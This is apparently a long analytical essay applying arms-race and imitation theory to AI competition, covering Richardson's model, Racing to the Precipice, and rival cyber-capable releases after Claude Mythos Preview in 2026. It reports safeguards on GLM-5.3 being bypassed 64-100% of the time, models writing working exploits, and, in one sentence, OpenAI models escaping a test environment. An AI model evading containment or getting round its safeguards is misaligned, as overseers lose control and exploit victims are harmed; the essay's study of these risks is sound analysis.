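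Dunne and colleagues studied 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, looking at changes within each country over time. They separated a country's rivals from its "security web", the wider group of states that affect its security. Spending by the whole web had a clear effect on a country's own spending, but spending by rivals alone had a small effect that they could not distinguish from zero. If Madison's mechanism were the main one, rivals' spending ought to have mattered most. The finding suggests that governments respond more to conditions in their region than to one enemy's budget, though sixteen years is a short period for detecting a slow reaction.

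### Budgets driven from within

Some critics reject the idea that countries arm in response to their rivals. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought that the histories of individual weapons show this idea to be highly dubious at best, and that countries arm mainly for internal reasons. On this view, armed services want the newest equipment, manufacturers want orders, engineers improve whatever they built last, and they cite the foreign threat mostly to get funding.

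Most of this debate concerned the American–Soviet nuclear competition. In *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), the political scientist Graham Allison and Frederic Morris explained American weapons largely by the interests and routines of the organisations that developed them. The Minuteman missile fits their account. By late 1961, American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The Air Force still wanted thousands of Minutemen, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, eventually settled on 1,000. That number is easier to explain as a compromise within the American government than as a response to Soviet forces.

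In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's published forecasts from the 1960s with the number of missiles the Soviet Union went on to deploy, and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. This challenged the common belief that American officials habitually exaggerated future Soviet forces and then built more than they needed, which provoked the Soviets in turn. Wohlstetter also questioned whether the two countries were racing at all, since American spending on strategic forces had been falling for years, after inflation, while Soviet forces grew.

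His evidence is strong against the story about exaggerated forecasts, but it doesn't rule out a reaction. In Richardson's equations, a country with far more arms than it can comfortably afford will cut back while its rival catches up. If the pair that settles at 20 starts with 40 units in the first country and 10 in the second, the first country's arms initially fall at a rate of 25 a year and the second's rise at a rate of 20, even though each is reacting to the other throughout. Spending may also have been the wrong measure. In the early 1970s, the United States fitted several warheads to each of many of its missiles, so its warhead count rose steeply while the budget fell. American officials had at first justified this as an answer to Soviet missile defences.

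The internal explanation better explains which weapons a country buys and who profits. Collier and Hoeffler found that the least democratic countries spent about two percentage points of GDP more on their forces than the most democratic ones, other things being equal, and they mention that Nigeria's navy came to have more admirals than ships under military rule. But their estimate of the effect of neighbours' spending already controls for differences in democracy, so that kind of domestic politics can't account for it. The two explanations also work together, since an air force that wants more missiles is much more likely to get them if it can point to a rival.

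The internal pressures driving AI development include commercial ones, which are probably stronger than anything Allison described. This makes it especially easy to mistake parallel development for a race.

### Is AI competition an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in AI is not an arms race. He used a fairly strict definition, under which rivals in an arms race increase their military spending or forces at abnormally high rates in response to each other. Military spending on AI was then a very small share of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the computer than to a battleship, and countries adopt it mostly for civilian reasons.

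Scharre still worried that militaries afraid of falling behind might cut testing short and deploy unsafe systems, and that automation could speed up combat until people lost control of it. He objected that the term "arms race" directs attention to the quantity of weapons, when the danger lies in how carelessly states adopt them.

Most academic writers seem to agree with him about the definition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because the technology has so many uses, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications.

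American politicians often say the opposite. Gary Palmer, a Republican congressman, told a hearing in 2025 that the United States was "in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. People who hold this view can reply to Scharre that the military share of AI spending doesn't matter, because whichever country has the best general-purpose model can quickly put it to military use.

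This reply has become stronger since 2021. A cyber-capable model is both commercial software and a means of attack, so a small military budget for AI is a poor guide to how much capability a state could use. But a race also requires each side's effort to respond to the other's, and large capabilities on both sides don't establish that. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China meet this condition. They see much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win a race would be unlikely to let its opponent buy the equipment. This is good evidence against an all-out race between the two governments, but weaker evidence against a race between companies, which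 can compete whatever their governments do.

Asking about one capability at a time is probably more useful. Competition in AI translation is not an arms race by any sensible definition, but competition between rivals to find flaws in each other's military networks could easily be one.

### Race talk as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) focuses less on whether the race is real than on how people use it. He argues that officials and companies invoke it to resist regulation, reasoning that a country must win first and can deal with safety afterwards. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules.

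Companies have made similar arguments. In submissions to the American government in March 2025, OpenAI argued that state laws on AI could harm national security as well as the economy, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The tactic predates the current models. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese ones.

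Abiri sees a comparable pattern in China. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the general licensing requirement in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He admits that the evidence here is more circumstantial, because the government does not deliberate in public.

He argues that the case for giving up regulation assumes that speed will create a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers a lot, and that the lead will make the country safer than the rules would have. He disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is his best point, and the UK and American tests of Kimi K3 give it some support. It is less decisive for cyber attacks, where a lead of a few months could be long enough to do damage.

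A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. OpenAI would benefit from less regulation whether or not China was catching up. Companies also don't talk about a race only to oppose oversight. In its submission, Anthropic spoke of maintaining American dominance and asked the government to remove obstacles to deploying AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. Still, on this record, a company's references to China are poor evidence that it is reacting to China.

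Talking about a race may also help to create one. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Officials who come to believe they are in a race react more strongly to whatever the other side does, which means a higher k in Richardson's equations. A higher k could keep a build-up growing when it would otherwise have levelled off.

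### Racing to the Precipice

Countries in Richardson's model compete by adding arms, but AI developers can also compete by leaving out precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of competition. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that everyone suffers.

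A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would want to depart on its own. It depends on what the teams know:

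- If they know nobody's skill, not even their own, each chooses s = μ / (ne).
- If each knows only its own skill c, it chooses s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1).
- If everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses s = (its lead over the next team) / e.

In each case s is at most 1. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from these formulas, when μ = 2, which means that differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as caution.

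| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. More surprisingly, knowing how capable the teams are can increase it too. A team that knows its skill is middling takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind must give up most of its caution to stay ahead. With enmity at e = 1, the risk of disaster that the leader accepts rises from 20% to 80% as its lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

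These patterns have exceptions. When skill matters less (μ = 1), two teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 56% risk if each knows only its own skill and 42% if everything is public, so more knowledge makes them safer. If enmity is very low, adding a third team can also slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and so can be more cautious.

The model makes strong assumptions. There is a single race with a single prize, and nothing the losers build matters. Skill is fixed, so no team can hire better engineers or steal a rival's work. All the teams understand the risk equally well and agree that disaster is the worst outcome. They cannot negotiate or inspect one another. Caution always slows a team down, although in practice a company may sell more if its customers trust its product, and a developer may lose months fixing a faulty model.

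Of the assumptions, that of a single prize fits the AI models of 2026 least well, because developers release one model after another and a company that loses one round can win the next. It fits better if one system could give its owner a permanent advantage, which is the case Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind. Their percentages are therefore not forecasts. The incentive they identified may still apply: a developer that fears a close rival has more to lose by being cautious. A rival can therefore affect a developer's behaviour even if the developer builds nothing it would not have built anyway.

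### What later models changed

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information about capabilities increases the risk when rivals discover that they are close, and reduces it when they discover that one is far ahead. Publishing test results could therefore make a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous. AISI's tests already reveal a good deal about the relative strength of leading models.

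Another model, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the race for a prize with the fear of what a rival would do with it. According to Hatz, closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous in this model, and investment in safety can increase the risk. A developer with better safety techniques may feel able to deploy a less mature system sooner, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Safety research would still be worth doing, but the extra speed could cancel some of its benefit.

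*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models AI development as a race over many rounds rather than a single decision. In each round, teams can follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster but risks a setback or a penalty if somebody notices. Teams copy those that do better. The outcome depends mainly on how long the race lasts. If a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety win, often harming society, and regulation can help. If the race is long, under some conditions society would gain from more risk-taking and strict rules would do harm. Cruz and Abiri could each find support in this model, depending on how soon they think the race will end.

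## Imitation: which rivals copy a capability, how fast, and what stops them

Richardson's equations describe how strongly one country responds to another's arms, but not what it acquires or why. A country may be imitating its rival (political scientists also call this emulation), or the two may be developing similar capabilities in parallel.

### Three tests

Three questions help to separate imitation from parallel development:

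1. Did the response follow the rival's move, with enough time in between to build the capability?
2. Did the party that responded give the rival's move as its reason?
3. Did it depart from its earlier plans?

Timing can rule out imitation but can't prove it. A company that announces a comparable model two weeks after its rival must have started work before the rival's announcement. If it takes a year, it may have copied the rival or just been slower. A stated reason is better evidence, although a rival is also a convenient excuse for spending money. The best evidence is a change of plan, because a company that was developing its model independently had no reason to change course, but companies and ministries seldom publish their plans.

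One case involving the Chinese company Baidu passes all three tests. Baidu had committed to closed models, whose weights stay private. After its competitor DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a motive, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Baidu copied a release policy rather than a capability, but few cases of copied capability are as well documented.

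### How standing armies spread after 1445

Charles VII began Madison's sequence in 1445, when he put about 1,500 "lances" on permanent pay, roughly 9,000 men in all. Each lance was a small team of an armoured horseman, archers and attendants. His motive was largely domestic, and he was not responding to a neighbour's standing army. A truce with England had left bands of unemployed soldiers plundering the French countryside, so he hired the best of them and sent the rest home.

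Burgundy is the clearest case of imitation. Its duke, Charles the Bold, ordered the creation of 1,250 permanent lances in 1471, while he was in conflict with the French king. His companies took their name and much of their organisation from the French ones, and they replaced an older system of calling out vassals. He also hired Italian captains and borrowed from Italian practice. Swiss pikemen, mostly militia, defeated his army repeatedly in 1476 and 1477, and he died in the last battle. The militia's success fits poorly with Madison's argument from Rome's veterans.

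Spain is harder to judge. Ferdinand and Isabella created a permanent force of about 2,500 cavalry in Castile in 1493, a year after conquering Granada and shortly before fighting France in Italy. They may have been copying France, or keeping some of the soldiers they already had.

The German lands first imitated the Swiss. In the 1480s Maximilian of Habsburg, who was fighting the French in the Low Countries, raised pikemen on the Swiss model and paid them by the campaign. Most German princes kept few permanent troops until they saw what unpaid armies could do to their territories in the Thirty Years War of 1618–48. The Habsburg emperor kept some regiments in peacetime from 1649, and Brandenburg followed over the next decade or so.

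England's peacetime army grew out of its own civil war. Parliament disbanded most of the victorious army in 1660, but Charles II kept a few regiments. The army expanded greatly after 1689 to fight Louis XIV of France, and Parliament cut it when peace came. This supports Madison's view that the sea protected England enough to let it choose whether to keep a large army in peacetime.

Poland was exposed, but its leaders saw the danger late and lacked the money, time and independence to match their neighbours' armies. From the 1560s Poland kept a few thousand permanent troops, mainly against Tatar raids from the south. The nobles resisted paying for more, partly because they feared what a king might do with them, and Russia later helped to keep the army small. In October 1788 the Polish parliament voted for an army of 100,000. It had raised far fewer by the time Russia invaded in 1792, and by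 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

| Country | Lasting peacetime force | Years after 1445 | Evidence that it copied France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy | 1471 | 26 | Strong |
| Castile | 1493 | 48 | Mixed |
| Poland | 1563 | 118 | Weak |
| Habsburg lands | 1649 | 204 | Weak |
| England | 1661 | 216 | Weak |

Historians dispute much of this story. Michael Roberts placed the decisive change in European warfare between 1560 and 1660, while Jeremy Black put more weight on the decades after 1660. David Parrott has stressed how long rulers kept hiring armies from private contractors. The claim that Charles VII was first is also doubtful, since the Ottoman sultans already had permanent infantry and Venice kept soldiers on long contracts.

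Madison was right that nearly every large state on the continent had a standing army by 1788. But most took far longer to raise one than simple imitation would require, and several had reasons other than matching a rival.

### Why some rivals copy and others don't

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that competition makes states alike. No authority protects them, so those that fall behind suffer, and the rest copy whatever has worked best. The state they copy need not be their nearest rival. Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia when it hired a German officer in 1885 to rebuild its army along German lines. Argentina, which feared Chile, brought in German instructors around 1900. Chile's build-up probably influenced when Argentina acted, but both countries took their methods from the German army, which had defeated France in 1871.

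Waltz described a tendency, so his theory can't predict which state will copy a rival, or when. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that adoption depends on how much a new method costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required major organisational change, and only the United States, Japan and Britain had built large carrier fleets by the end of the Second World War. Suicide bombing costs little, and many newer armed groups adopted it, but older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

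On Horowitz's account, few organisations are likely to train frontier models, because training costs so much. Many more can afford to run a model whose weights someone else has published. Their obstacle is likely to be organisational, since a ministry has to find skilled staff and change how it works before the model is of much use.

Waltz and Horowitz both accept that a state willing to pay and to change can usually copy a rival's capability. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, disagree when it comes to the most advanced weapons, arguing that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They compare the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and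 Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China struggled to match the American fighters even though it had far more opportunity to spy on its rival than Germany had.

Copying advanced aircraft is difficult because stolen blueprints don't contain the experience engineers need to find and fix small faults. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, the Gillis give the example of software with 5.9 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, a fighter with a million lines of code would have about 5,900 defects, and real fighters have several million lines. Any one of many small problems can ruin a mission. According to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine aircraft.

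A critical response, The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), points to other barriers, including export controls and intellectual property law. If these hold imitators back, complexity explains less of their difficulty. The article also criticizes the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade, through which countries can buy weapons they could not copy. Both objections matter for AI, because the United States restricts chip exports and anyone can download some very capable models.

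### The spread of cyber commands

Military cyber organisations spread much faster than standing armies did. According to CSO Online, ten countries had operational cyber commands in 2007 and 61 had them eight years later. Two-thirds of the 61 were outside NATO, so coordination within the alliance can't explain most of the growth.

The count alone meets only the timing test for imitation. All these countries were connecting their armed forces and public services to the internet in the same years, and all could read about the cyber attacks that disrupted Estonia in 2007. Many might have created such a force even if no rival had one. A government can also add to the count simply by renaming an existing office and putting a general in charge.

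Blessing (2020), in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, addressed this last problem by separating a country's decision to adopt a cyber force from its later implementation. He used a statistical method that follows countries from one stage to the next and estimates how each factor affects each step. He considered the usual methods inadequate for this because they mostly measure whether and when a country adopted something. His approach allows for the possibility that a rival's cyber command prompts a government to found its own, while money and military politics determine whether it ever becomes capable. If so, Madison's mechanism could explain why cyber commands exist without explaining how capable they are.

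### How far behind are the copies?

Tests of AI models let us measure how long rivals take to catch up. Most estimates compare open models with the best closed ones. An estimate of four months means the best open model performs about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. The table below lists its estimates over time, from *Open-weight models*, alongside those from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

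| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, open behind closed | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, open behind closed | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, open behind closed | July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Simulated network attack, open behind closed | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability, open behind closed | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

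Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models is a separate measure from the gap between open and closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. Imitators may therefore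 match individual skills sooner than the ability to combine them in a long attack. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. It found the model further behind in general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Public tests may make the copies look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly will make it look weaker than it is. The newer models still seem useful in practice. Cloutier,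 Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a competitor's open release is dangerous. But Lambert (2026), who thinks many people exaggerated the danger of open models, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*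 that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set. Their agreement on the capability is somewhat more credible because they disagree about the danger.

The timing is less certain. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from October, when Epoch published the estimate, gives about the date of the announcement. So GLM-5.3 had either matched Mythos Preview or come close to it, depending on the test and the starting date.

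A slightly weaker model can still do damage. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious website.

More recent results suggest an even smaller gap on some tasks. The testing company Vals had models try to hack simulated company networks, according to the Russian news report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* on the-geek.ru. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, at a cost of $2 or $3 per attack, while the best OpenAI model, which only trusted partners could use, completed 81%. But this eight-point gap doesn't show how many months behind DeepSeek is, and it may be small because the tasks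 were too easy to separate the models.

The best closed models have also improved. The OpenAI models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range built and repaired their own tools, which Help Net Security reports AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model could do the same by mid-2027.

We can't tell from these figures whether anyone was imitating. Companies that ignored one another could also trail the leader by a steady six months if they had fewer chips. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai called its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". If the title is accurate, the model's hacking skill was partly a by-product of making it better at programming, which Z.ai had commercial reasons to do whether or not Mythos Preview existed.

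### Distillation and other ways to copy

A rival can copy a stronger model more directly through distillation, which doesn't require that model's weights. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, but the method clearly works. Researchers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens of its output, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch estimates, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less computing.

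The copies get worse as they get smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than in general use. Training a model to reason through long tasks probably still requires reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures.

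Distillation also requires access to a model's answers, so restricting the model's release makes this kind of copying harder. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at writing exploits. This is plausible if Kimi K3 was trained on answers from public models that refused to write exploits, but nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how the company trained it.

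Restriction can't hide that a capability exists. Once one laboratory succeeds, the others know that the same effort is likely to succeed. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first showed it was possible. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, in some cases using several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

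### Chips, staff and experiments

Computing is the largest obstacle to copying. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut the computing a follower needs to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times. Epoch doubts that copying can make up the whole difference.

American export controls keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies, and China's own chip industry is behind. Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Epoch thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is far less sure about the longer run.

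Laboratories evidently still need to run experiments even when they know what a rival did. MiniMax and Z.ai get ideas from other laboratories, but they still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Competition for staff also limits imitation, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move to the richest laboratories as well as away from them.

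A follower can sometimes avoid the most expensive step, training a new base model. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training on text and code. It announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. A rival that already has a good base model can therefore respond much faster than a rival that has to train one first.

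### Does AI fit the Gillis' account?

AI resembles aircraft in some ways. The leaders in AI have kept their lead for years, although rivals can read many of their methods and query some of their models. A description of the finished product doesn't replace computing power, experiments and experienced staff, just as it doesn't replace engineering experience in aircraft.

Germany needed about three years to match the *Dreadnought*, while open AI models match closed ones in well under a year. This comparison is partly misleading, though, because AI improves so fast that a lag of a few months is a large gap in capability. By AISI's figures, the length of cyber task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader's models can do tasks 1.8 times as long as those of a rival four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as those of a rival seven months behind. The ratio stays the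 same as long as the lag does, even as both sides improve.

The larger difference is that an unreliable copy of a cyber-capable model can still be useful, while an unreliable copy of a fighter is nearly worthless. A pilot needs the engine to work every time, but an attacker needs the model to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. AISI estimated that a long run on its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so many attackers could afford to keep trying. In practice, a defender may notice the early failures and block later attempts.

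This helps the attacker more than the defender. A hospital that uses a cheap model to repair its systems can't accept nine bad patches for each good one unless it has staff or tools to tell them apart. The Gillis' argument about small faults therefore holds better for defence than for attack.

Which rivals can copy a capability depends on how soon they want it. Only a few companies and states have the chips and staff to match the best model soon after it appears, much as the Gillis would expect. Many more can use an open model of similar ability within about half a year, without training anything, provided that developers keep publishing such models. A government that can tolerate the delay has less reason to train its own. One that fears an attack before an open model is available has to build a model, buy access or strengthen its defences.

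## What rival developers did after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, only to chosen organisations. A rival could match the capability, the restricted release, or both. The table lists the main releases of the next eight months. Its fourth column names who supplied the evidence about cyber skill, because a company's tests of its own product deserve less weight than tests by others.

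| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it | Who supplied the evidence | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and 7 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, then GPT-5.5-Cyber | Thousands of developers, then selected defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI | Restricted release, in part |
| Late April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | British and American government testers | Much of the capability |
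| 16 June | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Anyone | American government testers and two security companies | Neither, though it did well at finding flaws |
| 24 June | 360's Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen | Intended for businesses | 360, with 105 flaws confirmed by Chinese authorities | Capability, by 360's account |
| 21 July | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Google | Restricted release |
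| 14 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Selected partners, then anyone | Z.ai, Anthropic, Irregular and American government testers | Most of the capability, and a two-week restriction |
| 30 September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders | Google | Restricted release |
| 29 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Vetted defenders, then paying customers from 10 November | Google | Capability, by Google's account, and a 12-day restriction |
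| November | New models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI | The public, though Alibaba kept its weights | The developers | Neither |

### OpenAI had a similar model already

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That was too soon for OpenAI to have trained the model in response, so the release isn't evidence of imitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* calls GPT-5.5 "OpenAI's answer" to Mythos, but OpenAI could at most have changed the launch date or the marketing in response to Mythos.

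*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reported in May that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and pointed out that anyone could use the OpenAI model. American tests gave more mixed results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2. CAISI switched off the safeguards around both models for these tests, so the public version of GPT-5.5 would have been less useful to an attacker than its score suggests.

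OpenAI's cyber variants came from a different kind of decision, about who should have access to cyber capabilities. According to Neowin, a technology news site, the company offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers in April, just after Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few companies. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the exploit but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs it, and in OpenAI's example it broke into a test server. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

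Anthropic restricted access to its model, whereas OpenAI released its model but limited what it would do for different users. A company can train a more permissive variant in weeks, so the timing allows for imitation. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't name Anthropic or Mythos, and its access policy was more open. If Mythos influenced OpenAI, it probably did so by showing that security teams would pay for such a product.

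### Google built its own despite having access

Google was one of the first Glasswing partners, so it could already use Mythos Preview when it built its own cyber model. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a variant of a small Gemini model that helps defenders find, check and patch flaws. It runs only inside CodeMender, a patching tool that Google unveiled in October 2025, six months before Mythos. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026) quotes Popa and Flynn as saying that the technology's "dual-use nature" called for limited access, and that defenders should get a head start. Anthropic had given the same two reasons for Glasswing.

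Google did not claim that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber equalled Mythos. In Google's own test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the new model found 55 confirmed problems, against 47 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already surpassed. The new model's advantage was its low price, which makes it practical for CodeMender to run it many times over a large program. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that Google uses the model on Chrome, Android, YouTube and other code. A company with that much software has good reason to want a cheap way to find flaws, whether or not a rival has an expensive one.

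The evidence for imitation is stronger in how Google released its largest models. In July it restricted only the cyber variant and put a general model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on sale the same day. At the end of September it held back a flagship. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a rollout that began with a select group in the company's Fairwind Program. Google changed its practice after Anthropic had changed its own. *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* (BOL News) reports that the change also followed OpenAI's July disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment, and that Google had joined a voluntary government scheme for access before release. Any of these could have persuaded Google to be careful, and so could the model's own capabilities. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in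 hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

Google restricted access to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only briefly. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google claimed better results than its rivals on tests of finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, and gave the model first to vetted defenders. Twelve days later, Google opened it to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). Patching takes months, so a 12-day head start is of little use to most defenders, though it may have given Google time to test its safeguards.

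### Zhou Hongyi's argument

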